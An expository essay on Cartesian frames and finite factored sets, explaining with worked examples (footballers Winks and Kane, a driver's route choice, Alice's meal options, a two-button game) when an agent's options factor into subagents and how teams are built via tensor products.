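# One agent or a team: factoring an agent's options and finding which part is the agent

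## What does it mean to ask whether a system is one agent or several?

In decision theory, an agent is something that chooses among possible courses of action and whose choice helps to determine what happens. Many systems fit this definition in more than one way. A football team defending a lead is one agent, which chooses its tactics and faces the opposing team, the referee and the weather. Each player is also an agent, with fewer choices and ten teammates to contend with as well. Both descriptions fit the same match, but they draw the line between the agent and everything else in different places.

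*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a corporation as one agent at one level of description, a set of departments at another, and individual employees, such as a chief executive, a janitor and some sales reps, at a third. These agents overlap. For example, a personal assistant can be part of the sales department and the corporation but not the finance department. The question also applies to a single neural network, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models as a collection of interacting subagents (agents inside a larger agent). The model combines the subagents' utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each subagent.

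"One agent or several?" sounds like a request for a count, but it runs together three questions:

- Can the whole's options be divided among its parts, so that each part makes some of the choices and the parts between them make all of them?
- Is a given part an agent?
- Is the whole an agent?

Whether a system's options divide into independent parts doesn't settle whether the parts are agents or whether the whole is one. A panel with two light switches has four settings, each combining a position of the left switch with a position of the right. The options divide perfectly, but few people would call the panel or either switch an agent. The joint options of two strangers in different cities, each deciding what to have for lunch, divide just as neatly. Here both parts are agents, but the pair isn't one in any useful sense. A pianist is an agent whose movements divide fairly well between the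 left and right hands, though neither hand decides anything.

An article in the New Statesman (2020) argues that some groups are agents. Once a group has reached a decision together, its members each play their part, much as the parts of a body carry out a person's choice. They usually do so without complaint, even if they would have chosen something else alone. The article traces the idea to the economist Michael Bacharach, who called it "team reasoning". How members reach and carry out decisions bears on whether the whole is an agent, but this evidence doesn't depend on how well the group's options divide among the members, or whether they divide at all.

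### What it takes to be an agent

Whether part of a system is an agent depends on what an agent is, and there is no settled definition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions, drawn largely from the work of the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It must be the source of its own actions, so a bird flapping its wings meets this condition but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. It must have a goal, and it must adapt its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

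They claim that no one can check any of these conditions without first making some other commitment. When a person uses a stick to feel the way or to hit something, one can draw the agent's boundary around the person alone or around the person and the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, so an observer needs some further principle to say which goals are meaningful. Whether a system adapts depends on what one counts as a change. A fixed rule that turns each input into an output adapts if any difference in output counts, but never adapts if only a change in the rule itself counts.

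Abel and colleagues call these prior commitments a reference frame and conclude that agency is always relative to one. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but their examples show only that an observer has to choose, not that every choice is equally good. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate they mention, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to treat something as an agent when doing so is the most useful way to understand it. By their own account, the argument is purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a reference frame and no proof.

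The four conditions help with the question of one agent or several mainly by showing how little is needed to divide a system's options. Dividing them requires a boundary and a list of what the system can do, but not knowledge of where its actions originate, what its goals are, or whether it adapts. A system's options can therefore be divided even when its parts meet none of the other three conditions, as with the light-switch panel.

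### Options, environments and boundaries

An *option* is one complete way an agent could choose to act. If the agent can observe something before it acts, an option is a whole *policy*, which is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe, such as "take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it at home". The *environment* is everything outside the chosen agent that helps determine the outcome, including other agents. The *boundary* is the line between the agent and its environment in a given description.

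Cartesian frames formalize these notions. Scott Garrabrant developed the theory and published it in 2020 as a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. His 2021 paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild presents part of it to philosophers.

Let W be a set of possible worlds, meaning possible outcomes described at any level of detail. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of states the environment can be in, and the dot is a rule that takes an option a and a state e and gives the resulting world a · e. When A and E are small, we can write the frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

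Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can go by the seaside or take the highway. The weather may bring rain, cloud or sun. The seaside road is slow in the rain and has a good view only in the sun, while the highway gets her there on time whatever the weather. They let numbers stand for the worlds, and each number measures how much she likes the result:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
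|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Here A contains the two roads, E contains the three kinds of weather, and seaside · sun = 7. This is the standard textbook decision matrix. The theory adds a way to compare matrices, in particular those that put the boundary in different places on the same set of worlds.

If the driver discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a pleasant view in any weather, her table gains a third row, 6, 6, 6. If she then commits to never taking that road, the table goes back to two rows. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, the ninth post in the 2020 sequence, counts the driver who has made this commitment as a subagent of the driver who hasn't. It also counts a football player as a subagent of the team, but as a different kind. The committed driver has fewer options and the same environment. The player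 makes only some of the team's choices, and the teammates who make the rest become part of the player's environment.

Bacharach's own example was about football, and it shows how the boundary moves. In the New Statesman's version Harry Winks has the ball in midfield and can slide it to Harry Kane down the left channel or the right. Pass and run have to happen at the same moment, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Suppose that they create a chance only if they pick the same channel, and leave the defenders out. With Winks as the agent, the frame is:

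| | Kane runs left | Kane runs right |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass left** | chance | no chance |
| **Pass right** | no chance | chance |

Winks cannot guarantee a chance, since each of his rows contains a failure. If we instead draw the boundary around both players, the agent has four options, one for each pairing of a pass with a run, and the environment has a single state because nothing outside the pair matters. Two of the four options guarantee a chance. The players and the pitch are the same in both frames, but moving the boundary changes the agent and therefore what it can bring about.

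Only A's position in the triple marks it as the agent. Swapping the rows and columns of the driver's table gives another valid Cartesian frame, in which rain, cloud and sun are the agent's options and the driver's choice of road is part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the dual of the original frame. Whoever writes down a frame has already decided what to treat as the agent, and treating the weather as one doesn't make it an agent in any ordinary sense.

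### When two frames describe the same situation

The number of rows in a table can be misleading, because some rows may be duplicates. Suppose the driver can look out of the window before she sets off. Each of her options is now a policy that names a road for rain, a road for cloud and a road for sun, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. The policy "seaside if sunny, highway otherwise" has the row 5, 5, 7. So does the policy "highway if it rains, seaside otherwise", because both roads are worth 5 under cloud. Each of the eight policies has the same row as the one that differs from it only under cloud, so the table has just four different rows.

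Two options a₀ and a₁ are duplicates if a₀ · e = a₁ · e for every state e in E. Two states e₀ and e₁ are duplicates if a · e₀ = a · e₁ for every option a in A. The *biextensional collapse* of a frame is the table left after deleting all but one of each group of duplicate rows and each group of duplicate columns. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent, or equivalent for short, if their collapses are the same table, ignoring the names and order of the rows and columns. The driver's eight-row table is therefore equivalent to a table with four rows.

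Such frames count as the same because an agent has no more power with two identical rows than with one. If two acts lead to the same world whatever the environment does, choosing one over the other makes no difference. Identical columns are redundant for a similar reason. If two states of the environment give the same result under every option, the difference between them doesn't affect what the agent can bring about.

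Whether two rows or columns are duplicates depends on how finely one describes the worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of snack. Someone can ask for chocolate or not ask. There may be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the person gets, the four columns all differ:

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
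|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **Don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose instead that the worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The kind of fruit no longer matters, so the four columns become two, one with chocolate available and one without. Asking gives 3 if chocolate is available and 2 if it isn't, while not asking gives 2 in both columns.

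The same thing happens to Winks and Kane. If the worlds record who went where, the pair has four different options. If they record only whether there was a chance, the four rows collapse to two, "chance" and "no chance", and the table no longer shows that there were two players. So the number of options an agent has depends on which differences between outcomes are counted, and that matters when writing those options as a product of the parts' choices.

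### What the theory takes for granted

Garrabrant and colleagues start from the assumption that an agent can freely choose among its options. They connect this with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The theory has no test for whether something has this power. One could write a frame in which a rock's options are to roll to the left or right of a tree, the environment supplies the wind, and the entries give the rock's final position. Every definition above would apply to it, including the ones about duplicates. A frame shows what follows if one treats something as choosing, but the decision to treat it that way has to rest on other grounds. A frame also keeps the agent formally separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, identify this separation as a feature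 of traditional models of rational action, and it fits poorly with an agent that is itself part of the world.

A frame also leaves out what the agent wants and what it will do. The numbers in the driver's table measure her preferences, but no rule in the theory makes her act on them, and the definitions would work just as well if plain descriptions of the journeys replaced the numbers. The table also doesn't include the probability of rain. Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities over environments as future work, and note that the theory can't express the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by how likely they are) without them.

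This makes the results general, since they hold for selfish and devoted players alike, but it also makes them less useful for learning whether a team is really a single agent. A participant in *Hierarchical Agency*, a discussion of agents made up of other agents, wants a formalism that can describe conflicts between the levels, and cases where the larger agent gains agency while the smaller ones lose it. He calls Cartesian frames a nice attempt in roughly that direction, but thinks their objects suit actions better than beliefs or goals. He seems right, because two players who share an aim and two who are quietly undermining each other can have exactly the same frame, as long as the same passes and runs are available to both pairs.

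## When can an agent's options be divided among its parts?

As a pair, Winks and Kane have four options, writing the pass first: (left, left), (left, right), (right, left) and (right, right). If the pair has committed to both using the same channel, it has only two options, (left, left) and (right, right). Every option in either set specifies a choice for each player, but only the set of four is the product of a set of choices for Winks and a set of choices for Kane.

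A set of joint options is a full product only if any choice by one part can go with any choice by the other. In the set of four, combining Winks's choice from one option with Kane's choice from another always gives an option in the set. In the set of two, Winks's pass from (left, left) and Kane's run from (right, right) give (left, right), which isn't in the set. The two passes and two runs make four combinations, but the committed pair has only two of them. Whichever channel Winks uses, Kane has to use it too, so one can't say that each player makes half of the pair's decision.

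### Factoring a bare set

That test starts with two known players. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines factoring for a set with no parts specified in advance. The paper is mainly about inferring the order of events from statistical data, but the definition applies to any set, including a set of options.

A partition of a set divides it into non-empty groups so that each element belongs to exactly one group. A partition is non-trivial if it has more than one group. A *factorization* of a set is a collection of non-trivial partitions, called factors, such that for every way of picking one group from each factor, exactly one element of the set lies in all the groups picked. If the set contains an agent's options, each factor stands for one part's choices.

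For Winks and Kane, one partition sorts the four options by where the pass goes and another sorts them by where the run goes. Exactly one option lies in both the group "pass left" and the group "run right". The condition can fail in two ways. First, the groups picked may have no option in common. If the pair has committed to the same channel, for example, no option lies in both "pass left" and "run right". Second, the groups may have several options in common because the partitions leave something out. If a third player could also run left or right and no partition recorded his run, two options would lie in both "pass left" and "run right".

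Garrabrant proves that this definition is equivalent to the mixing test for any number of parts. The test is that whenever you pick an element of the set for each factor, exactly one element agrees with each of your picks on the factor you picked it for. He calls the rule that builds this element a chimera function, because it combines the properties of different elements.

A set of four options has three partitions into two pairs:

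| Partition | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| **Where Winks passes** | (left, left), (left, right) | (right, left), (right, right) |
| **Where Kane runs** | (left, left), (right, left) | (left, right), (right, right) |
| **Whether the channels match** | (left, left), (right, right) | (left, right), (right, left) |

Any two of these partitions make a factorization, so four options have three non-trivial factorizations. There is also a trivial one, with a single factor that puts each option in its own group, which means that one part makes the whole choice. The parts are the two footballers in only one of the three non-trivial factorizations. In another, one part chooses where the pass goes and the other chooses whether the run will match it. This divides the pair's options exactly, but neither footballer makes the second choice.

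Each combination of groups, one from each factor, picks out one option, so the numbers of groups in the factors must multiply to the number of options. A prime number of options therefore has no non-trivial factorization. If there are five options, the number of groups in each factor must divide five, and it can't be one because every factor is non-trivial. So each factor has five groups, with each option in its own group.

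When the number isn't prime, the factorizations multiply quickly. Six options, for example, can fill a grid of two rows and three columns in 6! = 720 ways. The order of the rows and columns doesn't matter, so we divide by 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves 60. Garrabrant lists the totals for sets of up to 25 elements. Some of them, less the trivial factorization, are:

| Number of options | Non-trivial factorizations |
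|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,680 |
| 12 | 13,638,240 |
| 13 | 0 |

He was surprised to find that the sequence was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the standard catalogue, and added it in 2021.

The zeros in the table suggest that a small change to the options can rule out exact factoring. Suppose that either player can also stop play by going down injured, and that the worlds record only that play stopped, not who stopped it or what the other player was doing. The pair now has five options, the original four and a stoppage, so there is no exact factoring. This is true even though there are still two players, each with three choices.

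### Letting combinations repeat

The theory of Cartesian frames handles this case with a looser notion. Garrabrant and colleagues call a frame C a *multiplicative subagent* of a frame D if there are three sets X, Y and Z, and a function f that takes one element from each and gives a world, such that:

- C is equivalent to the frame with options X and environment states Y × Z, and
- D is equivalent to the frame with options X × Y and environment states Z,

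where f(x, y, z) supplies the entries of both tables.

X contains the part's choices, Y the choices of the rest of the whole, and Z what happens outside. If C is Winks and D is the pair, X contains the passes, Y contains the runs, and Z might contain the defenders' two options, covering the left or covering the right. The pair's frame has four rows, one for each combination of a pass and a run, and two columns. Winks's frame has two rows and four columns, one for each combination of a run and a defence. Both tables hold the same eight entries, and they differ only in whether Kane's run belongs to the agent or to the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the externalizing definition, because you get from D to C by moving some of D's choices into the environment.

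The stoppage doesn't prevent the division, because the definition requires only equivalence, which ignores duplicate rows. Let X contain Winks's three choices and Y Kane's three. Of the 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, four have both players carrying on, giving four different moves. In the other five, at least one player goes down, and all five have the same row, "play stopped". The nine-row table is therefore equivalent to one with five rows, so Winks is a multiplicative subagent of the pair even though five is prime.

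Exact factoring matches each option with exactly one combination of choices, while factoring with duplicates matches each option with at least one. Garrabrant points out that whenever one frame is a multiplicative subagent of another, we can build a factored set with three factors. The first represents the part, the first and second together represent the whole, and the third represents the outside environment. The factored set is exact, but the function from its elements to worlds allows duplicates, since it may send several elements to the same world.

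### Building parts from a partition

A single person's mind can also be divided into parts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to cook or eat out. If she cooks, she must also pick a recipe, and if she eats out, a restaurant. Shah describes her as a high-level planner, which decides between cooking and eating out, and a low-level part, which picks the recipe or restaurant.

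Suppose she has two recipes, curry and soup, and three restaurants, Thai, Greek and Mexican. She has five options, so no exact factoring can split them between a planner and a low-level part. Garrabrant and colleagues give a general method for splitting them with duplicates. It starts from any partition B of the agent's set of options A. Here B has two groups: "cook", which contains curry and soup, and "eat out", which contains the three restaurants.

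One part picks a group from B, and the other picks a *choice function*, which is a rule that selects one option from each group. A/B is the set of all choice functions. For Alice, "soup if cooking, Greek if eating out" is a choice function. With two recipes and three restaurants, she has 2 × 3 = 6 of them. If the parts pick group b and choice function q, the resulting option is q(b), the option that q selects from b.

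The low-level part needs a complete rule because it doesn't control whether Alice cooks. It has to have an answer ready in either case. The six rules and the two groups make 12 combinations, and each of them gives one meal:

| | Curry / Thai | Curry / Greek | Curry / Mexican | Soup / Thai | Soup / Greek | Soup / Mexican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cook** | curry | curry | curry | soup | soup | soup |
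| **Eat out** | Thai | Greek | Mexican | Thai | Greek | Mexican |

Each recipe appears three times and each restaurant twice, because each combination uses only half of its rule. If Alice cooks soup, the restaurant she would have picked makes no difference. The 12 combinations therefore reduce to her original five options.

The construction yields two multiplicative subagents of Alice. If we externalize the choice of group, the remaining agent is the low-level part, with six options, and "cook or eat out" belongs to its environment. If we externalize the choice function instead, the remaining agent is the planner, with two options. For an original frame (A, E, ·), the low-level part's frame is (A/B, B × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e. The planner's frame is (B, A/B × E, ⋄), where b ⋄ (q, e) = q(b) · e.

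Garrabrant and colleagues explain the construction with a team of two. Player 1's choice narrows the team's behaviour to a group of possibilities, and Player 2 then picks one from that group. This suits Alice's planner well, but Winks and Kane less well. If we partition the pair's four options by where Winks passes, the construction gives the other part 2 × 2 = 4 choice functions: always run left, always run right, run wherever the pass goes, and run away from the pass. Kane has only the first two, since he has to set off at the same moment as the pass. So the construction replaces him with a player who can react to Winks, and produces eight combinations when four are enough.

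To reconstruct Kane himself, we would need to know that the run in (left, left) is the same choice as the run in (right, left). The partition by passes doesn't contain that information, so it has to come from a second partition, by runs, which an exact factorization provides.

### Why the options don't reveal the parts

The construction works for every partition. Alice's five options have 52 partitions, 50 of which are neither a single group nor five groups of one. Instead of separating cooking from eating out, we could put curry and the Thai restaurant in one group, and soup and the Greek and Mexican restaurants in the other. The planner would then choose between these two groups, and the low-level part would have a rule such as "curry from the first group, Greek from the second". The mathematics is the same, but while people do decide whether to cook, it is hard to imagine anyone with a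 mental part that decides between {curry, Thai} and {soup, Greek, Mexican}.

An agent's options can also be divided without using partitions. Let X and Y be any two sets, and let g be any map from X × Y *onto* A, meaning that g assigns one of the agent's options to each pair (x, y) and every option appears at least once. We can then define f(x, y, e) as g(x, y) · e. The table for f, with a row for each pair, contains every row of the original table, and any extra rows are duplicates, so the two frames are equivalent. An agent with options X, whose environment includes Y, is therefore a multiplicative subagent of the original agent.

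To see how permissive this is, give one part two choices and the other three, and fill the resulting grid with Alice's five meals so that one of them appears twice. There are 1,800 ways to do it, or 150 if we ignore the order of the rows and columns. Here is one:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | curry | soup | Thai |
| **x₂** | Greek | Mexican | Thai |

In this division, the part that chooses the column can guarantee Thai food by itself, but it needs the cooperation of the part that chooses the row to get any other meal. One could make up a story about two impulses in Alice to fit this division, and a different story to fit each of the other 149. Larger grids allow many more divisions.

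Any agent with at least two options can be divided in this way, including the committed pair from the start of the section, whose only options are (left, left) and (right, right). Two people could each hold a switch, with the pair going left if either switch is on and right if both are off. The four combinations of switches cover both of the pair's options, so the options factor with duplicates into the choices of the two switch-holders. Winks and Kane failed the exact test on this same set of options. Because every set of two or more options passes the looser test, passing it is no evidence that a system has real parts.

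Shah warns readers not to expect the theory to show how to look at a neural network and find the agents inside it. The arithmetic above is one reason. Even a complete list of what the network could do would fit an enormous number of divisions into parts, and the definition of a multiplicative subagent would allow all of them.

### What narrows the choice

One remedy is to accept only exact factorings. This rules out all 150 of the grids above, along with the division into a planner and a low-level part, because five is prime. It also rules out the reactive version of Kane. But it still allows 60 divisions of a set of six options and more than 13 million of a set of 12. It also rejects some good parts, including two footballers who can each stop play.

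Exactness also depends on how much detail the worlds record. Shah describes a game in which Alice and Bob can each press a button or not. If the worlds record only whether anyone pressed it, the team has two options, "pressed" and "not pressed", and the players' four combinations of choices include duplicates. If the worlds record who pressed it, the team has four options and the factoring is exact. The players are equally real in both descriptions. Adding detail can always make a factoring exact if the detail records what each part did, but one has to know the parts to know what to record.

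Factoring is more useful when the parts are fixed in advance. If we already know that the candidates are Winks and Kane, and what each of them can do, then X, Y and the rule that combines them are all fixed. We can then ask whether every combination of their choices is available to the pair, and whether those combinations cover everything the pair can do. Both questions have definite answers, and either can be no. The committed pair fails the first test. A pair that could also call on a substitute would fail the second, because some of its options would depend on a choice that neither player makes. Factoring can therefore test whether the proposed parts make up the whole, but it doesn't discover what the parts are.

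Garrabrant suggests that probabilities could help with discovery. He imagines a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with its number and colour chosen independently. One could also describe the same four possibilities using artificial concepts adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is "bleen" if it is blue and 0 or green and 1, and "grue" if it is green and 0 or blue and 1. Colour and grue-or-bleen factor the bare set of four possibilities as well as colour and number do. Garrabrant proposes that colour and number are more primitive, and that finite factored sets can express this idea formally.

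The footballers' third partition, by whether the channels match, has the same structure as grue and bleen. Suppose Winks passes left 80 per cent of the time and Kane, choosing independently, runs left 70 per cent of the time. The channels then match 70 per cent of the time when Winks passes left and 30 per cent of the time when he passes right, so matching depends on the pass. It also depends on the run, for the same reason. Pass and run are the only independent pair among the three, so we can use the probabilities to identify the division into the two real players.

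This idea is promising but fails in simple cases. If both players choose left half the time, the channels match half the time whatever either player does. All three pairs of partitions are then independent, so the probabilities no longer favour any pair. Garrabrant acknowledges that his theory has no reasonable way to treat four equally likely possibilities. The reverse problem arises with two well-drilled players, whose passes and runs are strongly correlated even though different people make them. In any case, the probabilities are extra information that the option set doesn't contain.

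### Subagents with fewer options

Alice's options can also be divided by addition. Shah notes that she can be seen as a choice between two agents, one that picks from two recipes and one that picks from three restaurants. Since 2 + 3 = 5, there are no duplicates, and it doesn't matter that five is prime. Only one of these agents acts for each meal, as if a supervisor had decided which takes charge, whereas the planner and the low-level part both contribute to every meal.

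If Alice commits to eating out but hasn't yet decided where, she becomes the restaurant-picker, an *additive subagent* of the original Alice. Garrabrant and colleagues define C as an additive subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X contained in Y, and a function f from Y × Z to worlds, such that C is equivalent to the frame (X, Z) and D to the frame (Y, Z), with f supplying the entries of both. Alice's commitment removes some rows, as when the driver gave up the country road. The restaurant-picker has already chosen eating out over cooking, so that choice isn't part of her environment, as it is for the low-level part, for which it is still open.

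Additive division is as permissive as multiplicative division. Any subset of the rows gives an additive subagent, so Alice has 30 additive subagents that keep some but not all of her five options. This is harmless for most purposes, since nobody would mistake a commitment Alice might make for one of her parts.

Both relations are special cases of a broader one. Garrabrant and colleagues call C a *subagent* of D if C's agent takes part in a kind of game whose outcomes are D's options. Winks, for example, plays with Kane, and the outcome is what the pair does. The game may be unable to produce some of D's options, and C's agent may be the only player. If C's agent is the only player, C is an additive subagent, since its agent picks one of the options still open to it. If the game can produce all of D's options, C is a multiplicative subagent.

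### Splitting any subagent into a commitment and a team

Some subagents are neither additive nor multiplicative. Suppose a group of two children, Carol and Bob, is deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. Both will play whichever game they choose, and each has two ways to play each game. Before it decides, the group has 2 × 2 = 4 joint options in football and another four in baseball, for a total of eight.

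Carol the footballer has two options, and her environment includes Bob's two ways of playing football. She isn't an additive subagent of the undecided group, because she shares control of its football options with Bob rather than simply having fewer options than the group. She isn't a multiplicative subagent either, because no combination of her football choices and Bob's produces a game of baseball.

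We can get from the group to Carol in two steps. First, the group commits to football, which leaves it with four of its eight options. The committed group is an additive subagent of the undecided one. Then we treat Carol alone as the agent and Bob as part of her environment, which makes her a multiplicative subagent of the football team. Carol the baseball player has a separate frame, with different options and a different environment, which we would reach if the group committed to baseball instead.

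The *decomposition theorem* states that a frame C₀ is a subagent of C₁ if and only if there is some frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. Every subagent is therefore a member of a team, and the team is the larger agent after it has made a commitment. This includes purely multiplicative subagents, because the commitment may rule out nothing, and purely additive subagents, because the team may have only one member with any choices to make.

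Garrabrant and colleagues give a short proof. Since C₀ is a subagent of C₁, there is a game whose outcomes are options of C₁. Deleting the options of C₁ that the game cannot produce gives C₂, which has the same environment as C₁ and some of its options, so it is an additive subagent of C₁. The game can produce every option of C₂, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂. In Carol's case, the deleted options are the four ways of playing baseball. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

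For the children, the two steps match events that could really happen, since groups do choose a game and then play it. In general, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable C₂ exists. It's possible that no one ever made the commitment or formed the team that C₂ describes.

The relation can also hold in both directions at once. Suppose that a leader and her deputy are choosing a dessert for the two of them. The leader can choose cake, choose pie, or let the deputy decide. As a team they have two options, cake and pie, and nothing outside the team matters. With the boundary around the leader alone, the frame is:

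| | Deputy prefers cake | Deputy prefers pie |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose cake** | cake | cake |
| **Choose pie** | pie | pie |
| **Let the deputy decide** | cake | pie |

The leader is a multiplicative subagent of the team, because her choices and the deputy's together cover both of the team's options. But if she commits to never delegating, the third row disappears and the two columns become identical. The remaining frame is equivalent to the team's own, which has two rows and one column. The team is therefore also an additive subagent of the leader. Since each is a subagent of the other, knowing that one frame is a subagent of another doesn't settle which is the part and which is the whole.

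## How does the environment change the answer?

One can also start with two agents and build the team they would make, rather than dividing a whole into parts. The team's options are easy to find, since they are just the combinations of its members' options, but its environment is harder to work out. Each member's environment contains the other member as well as everything outside them both, so one has to take the members out of each other's environments and determine what is left.

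Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, gives an example in which the answer isn't what one would expect. Two players each have a button that destroys the Earth, and one press by either of them is enough. He calls this a unilateralist's curse game, after the problem that when several people can each take a drastic step alone, it takes only one of them to do it. Let 0 stand for a destroyed Earth and 1 for a surviving one. Each player then has this frame:

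| | Other player presses | Other player doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 0 | 0 |
| **Don't press** | 0 | 1 |

If we draw the boundary around both players, nothing outside it matters, and the frame has a single column:

| | Only state |
|---|---|
| **Both press** | 0 |
| **Only the first presses** | 0 |
| **Only the second presses** | 0 |
| **Neither presses** | 1 |

A player alone can make sure that the Earth is destroyed but can't make sure that it survives. The pair can do either.

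### Building a team from its members

In the theory, the *tensor product*, written ⊗, combines agents into a team. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post in the 2020 sequence, introduces it with the example of a mining robot and a drilling robot, either of which an AI supervisor can take over. The tensor represents a supervisor that directs both robots at once.

Let the two members have the frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). The team's options are the pairs in A × B. A state of the team's environment is a pair of functions, g and h. The function h takes an option of the second member and gives a state of the first member's environment, and g takes an option of the first member and gives a state of the second member's environment. The two functions must satisfy

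a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and b in B.

The resulting world is the entry in the team's table for the option (a, b) and the state (g, h). Here h describes how the second member fits into the first member's surroundings, g describes how the first fits into the second's, and the equation requires both descriptions to give the same world.

In the two-button game there are four possible functions g and four possible functions h, so there are 16 pairs to check. Suppose the first player presses and the second doesn't. The Earth is destroyed, so g must put the second player in the state where someone else presses. By the same reasoning, when only the second player presses, h must put the first player in that state. If both press, the equation holds whatever g and h are. That leaves the case in which neither presses. Here g and h only have to agree, and they can do so in two ways: either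 nobody else has pressed, or somebody has. Two of the 16 pairs therefore satisfy the equation, and the tensor has two columns:

| | Nobody else presses | Somebody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Both press** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only the first presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only the second presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **Neither presses** | 1 | 0 |

The first column is the pair's frame from before. In the second, the Earth is destroyed even if both players leave their buttons alone. Garrabrant calls such a column a *spurious environment*, since the story has no one else in it. But the calculation is correct, and he notes that it would give the right answer for a game with three people. Each player's table has a column in which the Earth is destroyed whatever she does. We labelled it "other player presses", but the table holds only 0s and 1s, so the column could also represent a third person pressing a button.

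Three of the four rows above are identical, and merging them leaves the rows 0, 0 and 1, 0, which is a single player's table with the columns swapped. So if there is a third button, two players acting together can guarantee only what one of them could guarantee alone. If there isn't, they can also guarantee that the Earth survives. Whether these players gain any power by acting as one agent therefore depends on whether a third person exists, even though their individual frames are the same in both cases.

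### Which columns can be removed

A *sub-tensor* is a tensor with some of its columns removed, subject to a restriction. Let X be the set of columns we keep. The frame (A × B, X, •), with its entries copied from the tensor, is a sub-tensor of C and D if:

- C is equivalent to the frame with options A and environment states B × X, and
- D is equivalent to the frame with options B and environment states A × X.

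If we put either member back into the environment, we must get the other member's original frame. The restriction lets us remove only columns the members' frames don't need.

In the two-button game, we could keep any of four sets of columns. If we keep only the first column and put the second player back into the environment, the first player's table has one 1 and three 0s, as it did originally. If we keep both columns, the table has two rows and four columns, with one 1 and seven 0s, and removing the duplicates gives the original table again. If we keep only the second column, or neither, the table has no 1s, so we can't recover a player who might see the Earth survive. The game therefore has two sub-tensors, one for a game with two people and one for a game with three. The definition allows both, so we have to find out how many people have buttons in order to choose between the two sub-tensors.

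Sub-tensors also connect team-building with the multiplicative subagents described earlier. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* calls one frame a *sister* of another in D if the two have a sub-tensor equivalent to D. A frame is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when it has a sister in D. Each player is therefore a multiplicative subagent of the pair in the two-person game and of the pair in the three-person game.

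Some pairs of frames have no sub-tensor. Suppose two agents each have complete control over the same lamp, so each has the options "on" and "off" and an environment with a single state. If one chooses "on" and the other "off", the lamp would have to be both on and off. No g and h satisfy the equation, so the tensor has four rows and no columns. *Multiplicative Operations* concludes that the tensor is for agents that don't overlap. For example, a sales department and its personal assistant can't be separate members of a team if both frames include control over whether the assistant sends a letter.

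The missing columns reveal an overlap only if both frames fully control something. Neither player in the two-button game does, because neither can ensure the Earth's survival. So if someone entered the same player twice by mistake, the tensor would have the same four rows and two columns as it does for two different players.

Spurious columns can also appear when one combines commitments. Garrabrant's example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which Alice and Bob each do better by defecting but would both be better off if both cooperated. One version of Alice has committed to cooperating and another to defecting. To recover the uncommitted Alice, who can do either, we combine them with an operation called the *sum*. It joins their lists of options and pairs every state of the first environment with every state of the second. The numbers are Alice's payoffs:

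| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The original game has only the first two columns. The last two would be correct if Bob could see Alice's move before making his own. This description includes everyone, but the committed Alices' frames don't specify what Bob knows. A restriction like the one for sub-tensors allows seven of the 16 possible sets of columns. One of the seven contains only the last two columns, in which Bob always reacts to Alice's move.

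### Recording more detail

The third person in the two-button game becomes a possibility only because the worlds leave out who pressed. If they record it, the first player's frame is:

| | Other player presses | Other player doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | both pressed | only the first pressed |
| **Don't press** | only the second pressed | neither pressed |

Both sides of the equation must now give the same record of presses, so h must return a state in which the second player presses when she presses, and the other state when she doesn't. The same is true of g. This leaves only one pair of functions, so the tensor has a single column containing four different worlds. Combining the members has therefore given us back the team, with nobody else in its environment.

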